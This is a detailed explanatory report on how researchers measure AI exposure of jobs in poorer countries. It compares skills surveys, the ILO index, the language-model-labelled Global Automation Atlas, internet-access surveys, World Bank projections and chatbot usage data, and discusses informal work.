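The surveys of poorer countries are old and incomplete. The STEP data date from 2012 to 2016, before ChatGPT and before many workers in these countries had smartphones. For countries with two rounds of PIAAC, Gmyrek and colleagues used the more recent one, so they can end up comparing a Belgian worker in 2023 with a Ghanaian worker in about 2013. Computer use rose over time in both surveys, so the difference in dates probably exaggerates the gap between rich and poor countries. The researchers acknowledge that it accounts for part of the gap they found.

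Sampling only towns probably has the opposite effect. Urban workers are likely to use computers and read at work more than rural workers do, so STEP may overstate average exposure in the countries it covers. All three studies left out skilled farmers in every country to make the surveys comparable, so the surveys can't be used to check the farm scores that dominate the fixed-score estimate for Burundi. In the sample of Lewandowski and colleagues, the surveys cover only two countries in sub-Saharan Africa, Ghana and Kenya.

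Missing answers matter more for that study than for the ILO test, because it uses several of STEP's reading questions directly. If the people who skipped them tended to read little at work, the remaining answers would make exposure look too high. Some STEP questions also match PIAAC's poorly. PIAAC asks how often people read professional journals or scholarly publications, while the nearest STEP question asks only whether they read reports. STEP has no questions about planning activities or organising time.

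To measure how much this loss of detail matters, Lewandowski and colleagues recalculated exposure using only the questions and answer options in STEP. The rank correlation with their main results was 0.69 for countries and 0.72 for occupations within countries. The wording of the questionnaire clearly changes the ranking of countries, while the choice between fixed-score indices barely affects it. Small differences between two countries' survey-based scores therefore mean little.

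Despite these problems, it is fairly safe to conclude that fixed scores overstated the exposure of the work people did in poorer countries in the 2010s. Caunedo and colleagues found that analytical work increased with countries' income even among PIAAC countries alone, a comparison that avoids STEP's missing answers and simpler questions. But the poorest PIAAC country in their sample was Ecuador, with about a fifth of American GDP per person. The size of the error in countries poorer than Ecuador is much less certain.

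### Low exposure or late exposure

Low computer use has become a weaker sign of low exposure to AI because people can now use AI on their phones. A clerk who keeps a paper ledger scores low because she doesn't use email or spreadsheets, but she can photograph a page and ask a chatbot to add up the figures. None of the 18 questions is about phones. Survey-based scores may therefore understate what AI could do for her, while fixed scores based on an American clerk's tasks probably overstate it.

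Whether a clerk's exposure to AI is low or just delayed depends on why she got a low score. If she handles the same information as an American clerk but keeps it on paper, a phone with a good camera may bring her exposure close to the American level. If she spends most of the day carrying files between offices, a language model can do less of her work, even with better access to AI. The surveys can't reliably distinguish these cases. Caunedo and colleagues even infer how much people read from how much they use computers, so a clerk who reads paper files all day would appear to read little.

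Some evidence suggests that countries with lower exposure can catch up. Lewandowski and colleagues compared two rounds of PIAAC in 13 high-income countries, the first mostly from 2011–2012 and the second from 2022–2023. Average exposure rose in every country except Hungary, mainly because tasks changed within occupations. Growing computer use contributed most. Countries that started with lower exposure tended to gain more, and Slovakia and Italy had some of the largest increases. But Slovak offices in 2012 already had reliable electricity and literate workers, so the same change may take longer or happen differently in Ghana.

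Caunedo and colleagues found no such catching up between 2006 and 2015 in a wider group of 42 countries. Analytical work grew by similar amounts in rich and poor countries, so the gap between them stayed the same. But they had only one measurement of each occupation's tasks and held it fixed over time, so their result reflects people moving between occupations. If Ghanaian clerks had switched from ledgers to spreadsheets during those years, their data would not have shown it.

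Gmyrek and colleagues find that workers in the jobs most open to automation usually have internet access even in low-income countries, which gives some reason to expect late exposure in at least this group. Direct evidence would require asking workers in the same poor country about their tasks at two different times. Of the countries Lewandowski and colleagues surveyed, China is the only one below high income with two rounds of data, and its survey covers only cities.

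## Country-specific scores made by a language model

The skills surveys are old and reach few of the poorest countries. In the *Global Automation Atlas*, Prashant Garg, Tommaso Crosta and Jasmin Baier avoided both problems by asking a language model about 18,797 O\*NET tasks in each of 124 economies, which together have about 99 percent of the world's people and output. This produced 2.3 million sets of labels.

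In the surveys, a clerk's tasks can differ from country to country. The Atlas uses the American task list for every country but varies the conditions around each task, such as machinery, wages and record-keeping.

### Four labels for each task

For each pair of task and country, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, received a short task title, the country's name and a long set of instructions. It was to consider ordinary workplaces in that country around 2026 and disregard leading firms, pilots and custom projects that depend on donors or vendors.

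The exposure label runs from 0 to 3. At level 1, technology helps with a task but doesn't noticeably reduce the labour needed. At level 2, it could take over a meaningful part of the task, and at level 3 most of it. Only levels 2 and 3 count as exposed. This test is stricter than technical possibility because the technology must also be cheap and reliable enough for typical employers to use less labour. The label also covers technology other than AI, including robots and ordinary payroll software.

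Another label records the main technology: physical machinery, software that follows fixed rules, planning and control systems, systems that predict or classify, or systems that transform information, for example by translating or drafting. The labour label separates substitution (called automation above) from augmentation, with a third category for tasks where both are plausible and neither clearly dominates. The last label records whether AI is central. AI is not central if the task could be automated in much the same way without a system that learns from data.

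One of the tasks is heat-treating metal parts with an acetylene torch. The researchers published whether the model counted this task as exposed in Belgium and in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, along with the model's reasons. The other three rows of the table are inferences from those reasons and the instructions.

| Label | Belgium | Democratic Republic of the Congo |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Exposed, because induction heating and robotic torches can replace manual work on many parts | Not exposed, because the work needs dexterity and expert judgement on site |
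| Main technology | Physical machinery | Probably none |
| Effect on labour | Probably substitution | No label, because the task is not exposed |
| AI central | Probably not, since programmed machines could do the work | No |

The Congolese answer is less convincing than it looks, because heat-treating by hand takes dexterity and judgement in Belgium too. The difference between the countries is presumably the cost of labour and the supply of equipment.

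For other tasks, the model's output hardly changes between countries. For the task of calculating costs for bills or commissions, its output for Saudi Arabia was that standard business software routinely does this, and its output for Burundi was nearly the same.

### American labels in poorer countries

Because the same model labelled every country, the researchers could test whether American labels transfer. In low-income countries, 43.2 percent of all task-country pairs are exposed on the American label but not on the local one, compared with 6.7 percent in high-income countries. About 57 percent of tasks are exposed in the United States and Canada, so roughly three-quarters of the tasks exposed in America are not exposed in a typical low-income country. Random variation in the model's answers probably explains little of the low-income figure, because it would affect high-income countries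 too.

The exposed share of tasks ranges from 3.3 percent in South Sudan to 61.6 percent in China. China's share is higher than that of any high-income country. The share also varies considerably within income groups. Among lower-middle-income countries, it averages 27 percent in sub-Saharan Africa and 48 percent in the Middle East and North Africa.

These percentages are shares of the American task list, and every task counts equally, whether or not anyone in the country does it. An air traffic controller's task counts as much as a crop labourer's. So South Sudan's 3.3 percent isn't a share of its workers and can't be compared with the ILO's 11 percent for low-income countries.

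American rankings of occupations by exposure transfer to other countries better than the levels of the scores do, although they fit poor countries less well. Local rankings have an average correlation of 0.76 with the American one in low-income countries, compared with 0.95 in high-income countries. Of the ten most exposed occupations in a low-income country, 4.6 on average are also in the American top ten, compared with 7.0 in a high-income country. Differences between occupations explain 48.8 percent of the variation in scores, differences between countries explain 43.9 percent, and the remaining 7.3 percent is specific to an occupation in a particular country. Lowering all the American scores by the same amount for a poor country would therefore correct much of the error, but it would not correct the ranking.

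Robots account for some of the change in rankings. Physical machinery is the main technology for about a quarter of exposed tasks in high-income countries but only about 5 percent in low-income ones. Factory jobs that rank high in the United States therefore rank lower in Rwanda, while clerical jobs stay near the top. As a result, Eloundou and colleagues' language-model scores correlate more closely with the Atlas scores for Rwanda (0.59) than with those for the United States (0.24). A ranking that covers only language models may thus transfer better than the 0.76 suggests. The level of AI exposure still transfers badly, since the model labelled AI as central to 43 percent of tasks in high-income countries and 6 percent in low-income ones.

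The error in American scores also varies by occupation. For general office clerks, 56 percent of tasks are exposed in low-income countries and 92 percent in high-income ones. The figures are 6 and 34 percent for health professionals, and 8 and 55 percent for market farmers. The proportional gap is smallest for clerks, which roughly fits the survey finding that their exposure varies little with national income.

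Country-specific scores hardly change the gap between women's and men's exposure to substitution. Averaged over 88 countries, women's exposure is 1.77 percentage points higher than men's. Differences in occupation alone would produce a gap of 1.97 points, and country-specific scores reduce it by 0.20. But women and men in the same occupation get the same score, so the Atlas can't show the differences in their tasks that the skills surveys found.

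### Tests against the technology people use

The strongest outside test for poorer countries uses a World Bank survey of the technologies firms use for common business functions, from manual methods to advanced equipment. The researchers fitted a statistical model to 11 of 12 countries at a time and predicted how sophisticated firms' technology was in the remaining country. Predictions from country-specific scores had a 12.6 percent lower error than predictions from fixed scores, and were more accurate in 11 of the 12 countries. The 12 countries included Burkina Faso, Ethiopia, Ghana and Kenya.

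This was a fairly easy test to pass, because the fixed-score model contained no information about the country. It predicted the same technology for Ethiopian and Korean firms in the same industry and business function. National income alone might have produced much of the improvement. Once the researchers removed the averages for each country, industry and business function, the scores explained less than 0.1 percent of the remaining variation. They conclude that the test supports the broad differences between countries but provides little evidence about particular industries within a country.

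A test on firms' use of AI had a tougher baseline, which combined fixed scores with the International Monetary Fund's index of how prepared each country is for AI. Adding country-specific scores improved predictions in 19 of 23 countries and cut the error by about 8 percent, but all 23 countries are in Europe. The finer detail also failed to match AI use here. After the researchers removed country and sector averages, the scores had a correlation of −0.30 with AI use, so sectors with unusually high scores for their country and type tended to use less AI than expected.

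The researchers last tested whether people in a country use Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, relatively more for the work that the Atlas scores as more exposed there. They compared each activity's share of Claude use in each of 95 countries with its share worldwide. For individual tasks, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with relative use only 0.02 standard deviations higher. For broad activities, the association was about 0.2. The result became imprecise when the researchers gave more weight to activities with more use. Claude users in poor countries are also unlikely to be typical workers, so even a strong association would have been weak evidence about other workers there.

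### What the model knows about poor countries

The model received no figures on electricity, wages or software use in South Sudan. All the information it used about the country came from its training data. Global Automation Atlas' *What the atlas measures, and what it does not*, a methods page for an earlier release, acknowledges that the country differences come from a model and not from direct observation of institutions.

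Much of a language model's training text about a very poor country may come from foreign journalists, aid agencies and development banks. The model could therefore produce plausible answers based only on what workplaces are typically like at that level of poverty. Consistent with this, measures such as national income, internet use, schooling and quality of government explain about 93 percent of the variation in average exposure across the 68 countries with complete data, but only 11 percent within income groups. The same pattern would appear if exposure really does depend mostly on a country's general level of development, so it doesn't show whether the model inferred most of its answers from how rich or poor the country is.

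When the model explains why it scored a task as exposed, it often mentions machinery, digital records and connected systems. For unexposed tasks, it mentions local knowledge and trust. These explanations may accurately describe what holds automation back, or they may only reflect what people usually write about rich and poor countries, so the researchers treat the patterns as hypotheses.

The labels for poor countries could overestimate or underestimate exposure, but underestimates seem more likely. Old or sparse text would make the model miss recent changes, such as the spread of smartphones. The rule against counting donor-supported projects also lowers measured exposure wherever donors pay for the software in clinics and schools. Overestimates are possible because the model may have drawn on vendors' announcements about systems that few people ever used.

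The labels also depend on the choice of model. The researchers had an OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 mini, label the tasks with no country named. For 75.1 percent of tasks, it agreed with Gemini on whether the task was exposed, and for 48.1 percent it gave the same level. They didn't repeat this check with countries named, so it is unknown whether another model would find the same gap between South Sudan and the United States.

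Other research also finds that models disagree more about levels of exposure than about rankings. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave three models the same tasks and scoring rules, and the highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest. In *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025), the share of British jobs with a score above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1 percent to 38 percent depending on the model, although models from different companies ranked the work fairly similarly. Newer models may agree more. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) found correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 between three recent models' scores for individual tasks, but it used different scoring rules, and one model's average was still about 14 percent higher than another's. These studies cover American and British jobs, where models' information is probably best, so disagreement about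 jobs in Chad could well be greater.

According to Northwestern's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, Yin and her co-authors have a more basic objection, that asking a language model to score exposure to language models is circular. This is less of a problem for comparing countries than for estimating the level of exposure in each, because a model that exaggerates what AI can do will exaggerate it in both countries. The comparison is still distorted if the model is wrong about one country in particular.

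Finally, the task list is still American. Trying to fix this by combining the Atlas with the skills surveys would take more than adding the two adjustments, because that would count some differences twice. For example, a lack of computers lowers a clerk's survey-based score and can also lead the model to label her tasks as unexposed.

### Replacing workers or helping them

The Atlas and the ILO's index seem to disagree about how automation would affect workers in poor countries. In low-income sub-Saharan countries, the Atlas labels 44 percent of exposed tasks as open only to substitution and 6 percent as open only to augmentation. Nearly all the rest could be either substituted or augmented. In high-income countries in Europe and Central Asia, 37 percent are open only to substitution and 10 percent only to augmentation. Rule-based software is the main technology for more than half of the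 exposed tasks in low-income countries, compared with about a quarter in high-income ones.

Gmyrek and colleagues, in their work for the ILO and the World Bank, give more hopeful estimates. They place about 17 percent of workers worldwide in the two lower gradients of exposure, which they associate more with augmentation, and about 8 percent in the two higher gradients, where the risk of automation is greater. In low-income countries, less than 3 percent of workers are in the higher gradients. The share in the lower gradients varies much less between countries.

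| | *Global Automation Atlas* | ILO index, as Gmyrek and colleagues use it |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | All automation, including robots and rule-based software | Generative AI |
| What gets the label | A task | A whole occupation |
| Meaning of augmentation | Technology reduces the labour a task needs, but people remain central | Exposure is moderate and uneven across the occupation's tasks |
| Scores | Vary by country | Same in every country |
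| Main shares | Percentage of exposed tasks | Percentage of all workers |

The ILO index and the Atlas can describe the same job differently and both be right. Suppose a shop assistant has ten tasks of equal weight. AI could take over three of them, which score 0.7 on the ILO's scale, while the other seven score 0.25. The average is 0.385 and the standard deviation is about 0.21, which puts the job in gradient 1. The ILO index therefore counts the whole worker towards augmentation. The Atlas would probably label the three tasks as substitution and leave out the other seven, so it would treat all of the job's exposed work as open to substitution.

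Part of the disagreement disappears when the shares are calculated out of all tasks. Only about 15 percent of tasks are exposed in low-income sub-Saharan countries, so tasks open only to substitution make up about 7 percent of all tasks there, compared with about 21 percent in high-income Europe and Central Asia. Both sources therefore find that a smaller share of all work is open to automation in poor countries.

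The definition of augmentation matters at least as much. Across all 124 economies, the Atlas labels 15.3 percent of tasks as substitution only and 3.8 percent as augmentation only. Another 24.1 percent are at level 1, where technology helps without saving much labour, and the Atlas doesn't count these as exposed. Counting them as augmentation would raise augmentation's share to 27.9 percent, well above that of substitution. A nurse's diagnostic work would be at level 1 if a tool made the diagnoses better but no faster, although many people would call that a clear case of augmentation.

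An earlier release of the project, which used different categories, supported the opposite conclusion. The Global Automation Atlas web page *Kenya and Zambia* gives Kenya a substitution share of 61.1 percent and an augmentation share of 93.1 percent. These add up to more than 100 percent because a task could count towards both. The project's *Key Findings* page accordingly described exposure as often "augmentation-heavy".

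The two sources still disagree when robots and ordinary software are left out. In the October 2026 version of the Atlas, most of the tasks for which AI is central in low- and middle-income countries are still open to substitution. The sources also differ on where augmentation is possible. The Atlas labels about 1 percent of all tasks in low-income sub-Saharan countries as open only to augmentation, compared with nearly 6 percent in high-income Europe and Central Asia. Gmyrek and colleagues find a more even spread, partly because their scores do not vary by country. Shop sales assistants hold 6.7 percent of jobs in Poland and 5.1 percent in Guinea-Bissau, and the index rates their work as equally open to augmentation in both countries.

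Neither side has strong evidence for its split between substitution and augmentation. The Atlas's second model chose the same labour label for only 48.5 percent of exposed tasks, compared with about 33 percent expected from guessing among three options. The ILO reading has some support from American data, where demand for labour fell as workers' average exposure rose but increased when exposure was more uneven across their tasks. But a shop owner in Guinea-Bissau may respond differently than an American employer would to software that does a third of an assistant's work, for example by hiring fewer assistants.

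The ILO's shares are the better starting point for estimating how many jobs generative AI could threaten, because they count workers. They do not show how many bookkeepers and bank tellers ordinary rule-based software could replace, because the ILO index does not cover that software.

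## Household surveys of internet access and informal work

An exposure score measures what AI could do in a job, but not whether the worker has internet access. Gmyrek and colleagues, who used skills surveys to adjust the ILO's scores, also used household surveys to count how many people in exposed jobs have access. They concluded that AI may disrupt work in poorer countries before workers there benefit much from it. Digital Watch's *ILO and World Bank paper says GenAI may deepen labour-market divides* describes their paper as a background study for the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*. The World Bank nevertheless drew a much more hopeful conclusion from nearly the same exposure figures.

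### Which exposed workers are online

For 32 countries, the researchers used survey answers on internet access to divide the jobs in the ILO's four exposure gradients into those held by people with access and those held by people without. For another 18 countries, they predicted each worker's chance of having access from sex, age, education, occupation and industry, along with national figures such as income, urbanisation and access to electricity. If a Rwandan clerk had a predicted 70 percent chance of internet access, her job counted as 0.7 of a job with access and 0.3 of a job without.

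The model's predictions were correct for 83 percent of the survey answers available for comparison. How good that is depends on how many people were online. If 80 percent were, predicting that everyone was online would have been right 80 percent of the time. The results also cover only seven low-income countries. Four of them (Burkina Faso, Guinea-Bissau, Mali and Togo) have actual survey answers, but all four are in West Africa and their data date from 2021. The figures for the other three, Ethiopia, Rwanda and Zambia, are predictions, as are those for India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, and China is not included.

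In Mali, 12 percent of jobs are exposed to AI and 10 percent of the people in those jobs have internet access, so only about 1.2 percent of all workers have both an exposed job and a connection. Most of these workers seem to live in the richest fifth of households. AI could assist 26 percent of workers in that fifth, and 22 percent of these appear to be online. That is about 6 percent of workers in the richest fifth, or roughly 1.1 percent of all workers in Mali. In Switzerland and Singapore, about a third of workers have exposed jobs, and all of them are online.

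Across the countries studied, AI could assist workers in 441.8 million jobs (gradients 1 and 2), but workers in 66.9 million of these jobs, or 15 percent, lack internet access. The share is modest because most of the jobs are in better-connected countries. In Guinea-Bissau, only 4.3 percent of shop assistants and 7.8 percent of car, taxi and van drivers are online, compared with nearly all in Poland. Gmyrek and colleagues think the true gap is larger, since they lack good data for many low-income countries.

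Jobs more open to automation (gradients 3 and 4) are mostly clerical and professional, and the people in them are much more likely to be online. In low-income countries, 13.2 percent of graduates have such jobs, and 72 percent of those graduates are online. The paper's introduction describes the protection these workers get from poor internet access as a "small buffer", but its conclusion describes it as "no buffer". "Small buffer" fits the data better, because more than a quarter of these graduates are offline, as are nearly a third of exposed workers in finance and business services in low-income countries.

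Part of the contrast between clerks and shop assistants may come from the method. In countries without survey answers, the model uses education and occupation to predict access, so it will tend to predict that a graduate clerk is online and a shop assistant is not. If office workers in Addis Ababa have unusually poor connections for people with their education, the estimate could overstate their access.

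The surveys also measure access at home more than at work. The Latin American and West African ones record household access, and for the richer countries the researchers chose a measure based on use outside work. A shop assistant may have internet at home but none at the shop. An earlier study of Latin America by some of the same researchers looked at digital technology at work and found that nearly half of the jobs AI could assist lacked it. Latin America is richer than West Africa or South Asia, so the 15 percent probably understates how many workers could not use AI on the job.

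### Disruption before benefit

Gmyrek and colleagues argue that AI may disrupt some jobs before it helps other workers, because the workers it threatens already have internet access. For example, a bookkeeper in Bamako could lose her job as soon as her employer buys the software, while a shop assistant who could use AI to track stock must first get a phone and a data plan.

A worker's internet access at home is weak evidence that her job is at risk. A bank can replace a teller with software even if she has no internet at home, and low wages can lead it to keep a teller who has it. The World Bank notes that shops in developing countries rarely install cashierless checkouts, since the sensors and software cost more than cashiers' wages. Low wages probably protect clerks less than cashiers, because a chatbot subscription costs little. They may not protect call-centre workers at all if a foreign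 client decides to automate. The household surveys record neither employers' use of AI nor job losses, so they cannot show whether disruption or benefit will come first.

The paper also warns of a longer-term risk that it calls a "white-collar bypass". In today's rich countries, office jobs helped women enter paid work and gave many young people a first step into better employment. If AI can do most office tasks before poorer countries have created many office jobs, those countries may gain few such jobs or none. The paper compares this with premature deindustrialisation, in which countries lose factory jobs before they have grown rich from them.

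A survey of existing workers cannot test this idea, because it cannot count jobs that were never created. World Bank figures suggest that jobs in the sectors most exposed to AI matter for growth. These sectors increased their share of employment in low- and middle-income countries from 2012 to 2023. In Kenya, information technology, finance and professional services provided 2 percent of jobs but 19 percent of growth between 2006 and 2019.

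### More to gain and less to fear

In the foreword to the *World Development Report 2026*, the World Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, writes that developing economies have "more to gain—and less to fear" from AI than richer ones. He says they have less to fear because less than a tenth of their jobs are susceptible to automation, compared with more than a third in high-income countries. The report's main text and the World Bank's press release (2026) give much lower figures.

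| Share of jobs | Low- and middle-income countries | High-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Open to automation | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| AI could assist | 16.2% | 18.7% |
| Total exposed | 20.7% | 32.9% |
| Open to automation, according to the foreword | Less than a tenth | More than a third |

The first two rows use the ILO's four gradients of exposure. The World Bank notes that other studies report more exposure partly because they use a lower cutoff.

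The foreword doesn't explain its figures, but "more than a third" is probably the share of jobs in high-income countries that are exposed in any way, which the ILO estimated at 34 percent in 2025. If so, the foreword compares automation alone in poorer countries with automation and assistance combined in richer ones. The press release uses the same measure for both groups, and by its figures a job in a high-income country is about three times as likely to be open to automation as one in a poorer country.

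A smaller share of all jobs is therefore at risk in developing countries, but graduates there have more reason to worry. In low-income countries, they are at least four times as likely as the average worker to hold an at-risk job. The World Bank acknowledges in its chapter on jobs that small losses can have "outsized importance" where few good jobs exist, as in parts of the Middle East and North Africa, where youth unemployment exceeds 25 to 30 percent and many of the unemployed are educated.

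The World Bank's growth projections are hard to reconcile with the claim that poorer countries have more to gain from AI. In the most optimistic scenario, AI raises potential growth in the 2020s from 1.2 to 3.6 percent a year in advanced economies and from 4.1 to 4.9 percent in developing ones, so the gain is three times as large in advanced economies. These projections assume that exposure and adoption stay at current levels, and lower adoption explains about two-thirds of the gap in productivity gains. Poorer countries could gain more than projected if they adopted AI faster.

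A better argument for the foreword's claim is that poorer countries lack expertise that AI could help supply. Sub-Saharan Africa had 2.9 physicians per 10,000 people in 2019, against a world average of 16.7. A tool that helps a nurse read a scan is more useful in a district with no radiologist, and the patient benefits even without internet access or a job. Kenya's judiciary uses an algorithm to assign more than 10,000 cases a year to mediators, and the people in dispute do not need internet access to benefit either. Gmyrek and colleagues count only workers who could use AI in their own jobs, so their figures leave out such gains.

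Lack of internet access may also be a smaller obstacle than their split suggests. People in Botswana, Pakistan and Zambia have used Ask Viamo Anything, a voice service, to put spoken questions to an AI system from a basic phone. Of the about 3.4 billion people who lack mobile internet, 3.1 billion live within range of a signal and stay offline for other reasons, including cost. Cost can change quickly. After Kenya removed a 16 percent tax on handsets in 2009, purchases tripled, according to a study by Deloitte and the mobile operators' association GSMA, whose members benefit from such tax cuts.

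But an internet connection alone doesn't lead people to use AI. Even among internet users, people in high-income countries were about 36 times as likely to use ChatGPT in April 2025 as those in low-income countries, although total exposure was only about three times as high. Gill was more cautious two months before the foreword came out, when Axios' *Poorest countries aren't set up to benefit from AI productivity* (2026) quoted him as warning that AI "could widen rather than narrow the gap" if developing economies lack the conditions needed to benefit.

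Much of the disagreement is about timing. Gmyrek and colleagues describe who is connected now, while the World Bank describes what AI could do once countries have reliable power, affordable connections and tools in local languages. Both could be right, but a government planning around the World Bank's foreword should treat the gains as conditional and the risk to its small group of office workers as already present.

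### What a job title means for a market trader

Both sets of figures depend on occupation codes, which are least informative for self-employed people. Suppose a market trader spends 45 hours a week buying, carrying and selling goods, which score 0.15 for exposure, and 15 hours on accounts, customers' credit and messages to suppliers, which score 0.60. (The scores are invented.) Her average exposure, weighted by hours, is 0.26.

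One statistical office might code her as a street vendor, with a score of 0.15 based on selling alone. Another might code her as a shop manager, with a score of 0.45 based on tasks she never does, such as supervising staff and running stock software. The index would understate her exposure in the first case and overstate it in the second. Labour statistics also usually classify people by their main job, so if she farms for half the year, the estimate may leave out either her farming or her other work.

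Formal task lists fit employees better because firms divide work into separate jobs. Some of the trader's most important work, such as judging which neighbour will repay a debt, may not be on any list. The *Global Automation Atlas* acknowledges that O\*NET has this weakness, especially for informal work.

### Who gains when there is no employer

When AI saves time in a firm, the employer decides whether that leads to more output, shorter hours or fewer staff, whereas a self-employed trader keeps the time she saves. If a chatbot saves her five hours of bookkeeping a week, she has no employer to dismiss her, even though bookkeeping might be classified as open to automation in an index.

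It is less certain that she earns more. To do so she has to find more customers, and if forty stalls sell the same tomatoes, she may only take customers from her neighbours. If every trader uses the same tool, competition could lower prices and pass most of the gain to shoppers. The World Bank describes a similar effect in skilled work, where AI can take over the expert parts of a job and let more people do it. Pay then falls unless demand grows. Informal trades may be especially prone to this because they are often easy to enter. The trader may still be better off working fewer hours, but income statistics would not show that.

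Self-employed people can lose work without anyone dismissing them. A typist who writes letters for customers outside a government office loses business if those customers start using a chatbot instead. Clerks who lose formal jobs may set up their own stalls, which would push down traders' incomes while unemployment hardly changed. An exposure index that scores each occupation separately misses the effect on traders.

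It also misses the effects of AI that other people use. In Kenya, the mobile-money service M-PESA has used AI to calculate credit scores for customers without bank accounts from their mobile-money and airtime records, and aimed to reach 18 million people. A trader who takes mobile payments might get her first loan this way while one who deals only in cash might not, yet both would have the same exposure score.

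### Informality and substitution across countries

The *Global Automation Atlas* offers some evidence on whether informality changes the kind of exposure a country has. Countries with more informal work have a smaller share of exposed tasks, but a larger share of those exposed tasks is open only to substitution. Among countries at similar income levels, however, more informality goes with a smaller share of substitution-only tasks, based on data from 92 countries.

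An invented example shows how both results can be true.

| Country | Income | Informal share of work | Substitution-only share of exposed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Low | 90% | 42% |
| B | Low | 70% | 46% |
| C | Higher | 50% | 34% |
| D | Higher | 30% | 38% |

In both the poorer pair of countries (A and B) and the richer pair (C and D), the more informal country has the lower substitution share. The positive association between informality and substitution across all four countries comes from income, since the poorer pair has more of both.

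The researchers suggest two reasons for the reversed result. Formal employment may raise labour costs faster than productivity, which gives firms more reason to replace workers. In Brazil, for example, stricter enforcement against informal hiring raised labour costs, particularly for less productive formal firms. Formal firms may also have the finance and records that automation needs. Both explanations are plausible, but the Atlas does not score formal and informal workers separately, so the result can't show whether a particular informal worker is more or less likely to be replaced. Poverty and informality are also so closely linked that their effects are hard to separate with 92 countries.

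### Use of AI in very small businesses

In the World Bank's survey of formal firms, about a fifth of those with 5 to 19 workers in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand used AI chatbots, compared with about a quarter in the United States. Larger firms used them more.

The most suggestive result for informal traders comes from Nigeria, where 21 percent of firms that keep their records mainly by hand used AI in some form, mostly through chatbots on phones. A business can evidently adopt AI without putting its accounts on a computer. But smaller firms seem to use AI less, and the people who run a registered firm with five workers probably have more money and schooling than a woman who runs a stall alone, so applying the 21 percent to her would be a guess.

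Household surveys could give a better estimate because they reach self-employed people whom business surveys leave out. The West African surveys already record occupation, household spending and internet access, so adding a question about AI use would show which informal workers use it and how poor they are. It would not show whether they benefit. In a Kenyan trial, an AI business adviser helped only owners whose businesses were already doing well.

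## Records of AI use and early labour market effects

Most evidence on who uses AI in poorer countries comes from the companies that run chatbots, because household surveys do not yet ask about it. Some researchers have compared the companies' records with exposure scores to see whether the scores predict use. Others have looked for early effects on work in job adverts and freelance contracts.

### Who appears in the usage data

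Anthropic compares each country's share of Claude use with its share of the working-age population. A score of 1 means the two shares are equal. In September 2025 Singapore scored 4.6 and Canada 2.9, while Indonesia scored 0.36, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Despite its low rate of use, India was among the five countries with the most total use in Anthropic's January 2026 report because its population is so large. By July 2026 Australia ranked first per person, with a score above six, according to *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says* (Tarre, 2026).

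Someone in Lagos who uses only ChatGPT doesn't appear in these figures. Each earlier release also covered a single week, such as 5 to 12 February in Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026), so a public holiday or a long power cut could distort the result for a small country. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) introduced continuous daily sampling.

OpenAI, Microsoft and the World Bank measure AI use in other ways. The table also shows how many countries Murugan and colleagues could match to their exposure estimates.

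| Data | What they measure | Countries matched | Whom they leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Claude use per working-age person | 114 | People who use other chatbots |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Each country's rank by consumer ChatGPT messages per person | 88 | Business accounts and users of other chatbots |
| Microsoft, early 2026 | Share of working-age people who use any of 19 AI sites and apps | 106 | People who reach AI in other ways, such as by voice call |
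| World Bank firm survey, 2026 | Share of formal firms that use AI | Not used | Farms, informal businesses and firms with fewer than five workers |

Microsoft's measure is probably the fairest to poorer countries because it includes Chinese and Russian chatbots as well as American ones. OpenAI's ranks show the order of countries but not how far apart they are.

In the firm survey, 20 percent of firms in the six developing countries, none of which is low-income, had recently used a chatbot, compared with 34 percent in the United States. The gap was much narrower among firms with 5 to 19 workers (17 versus 24 percent) than among larger ones (27 versus 51 percent).

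The World Bank used web traffic to estimate a 36-fold gap in ChatGPT use between internet users in high- and low-income countries. The estimate counts internet addresses, so a person with a laptop and two phones may count as three users. This inflates the figures for rich countries most, so the true gap may well be smaller than 36-fold, though it is unlikely to be as small as the threefold gap in exposure.

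### Whether exposure predicts use

Murugan and colleagues compared the companies' data with national exposure, which they calculate from fixed job scores and each country's mix of jobs. An increase of 0.10 in exposure, roughly the difference between India and the United States, was associated with 12 times as much Claude use per person and about 20 percentage points more adoption on Microsoft's measure (the paper's introduction gives 19). Countries in the top fifth for exposure were, on average, at the 86th percentile for ChatGPT use, and those in the bottom fifth were at the 15th.

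These results are weak evidence that the scores transfer, because rich countries have more office jobs but also better internet access and more money for subscriptions. National income alone explains 84 percent of the variation in Claude use between countries, compared with 77 percent for exposure. The regressions show how much of the relationship remains among countries with similar incomes, and then among those that also have similar shares of white-collar jobs.

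| Difference associated with 0.10 more exposure | No adjustment | Same income | Same income and white-collar share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude use per person | 12 times as much | 2.3 times as much | 1.01 times as much |
| Microsoft's adoption rate | 20 points higher | 12 points higher | 1 point lower |
| Percentile in OpenAI's ranking | 52 points higher | 18 points higher | 6 points lower |

Among countries with the same income, those with higher exposure use AI more. But the share of workers in white-collar jobs predicts AI use just as well, and exposure adds almost nothing to that prediction. None of the estimates in the last column is statistically distinguishable from zero. They are also imprecise, because exposure and the white-collar share are too closely correlated to separate with data on about 100 countries. For Claude, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from less than half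 as much use to about two and a half times as much. The test therefore can't distinguish good scores from a rough division between office work and everything else, but it doesn't show that the scores are wrong.

Comparing Somalia with Kenya shows why the unadjusted relationship is a poor guide. Somalia's exposure is 0.259 and Kenya's is 0.199, so the relationship would predict more than four times as much Claude use per person in Somalia as in Kenya. That is hard to believe, because Somalia is one of the poorest countries in the world. Its employment data may be misleading, but even accurate data would not show whether Somalis can get online.

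A test within income groups would compare countries with similar incomes, such as the Philippines (exposure 0.252) and Viet Nam (0.225). If people in the more exposed countries consistently used AI more, and internet access didn't explain it, exposure would have some predictive value of its own. The *Global Automation Atlas* has the closest existing result. After controlling for income, internet use and region, it finds a slightly negative correlation between exposure and Claude use per person. It also finds a positive correlation, of about 0.5, between exposure and the share of use that is for work. Exposure may therefore predict what people use AI for better than how much they use it.

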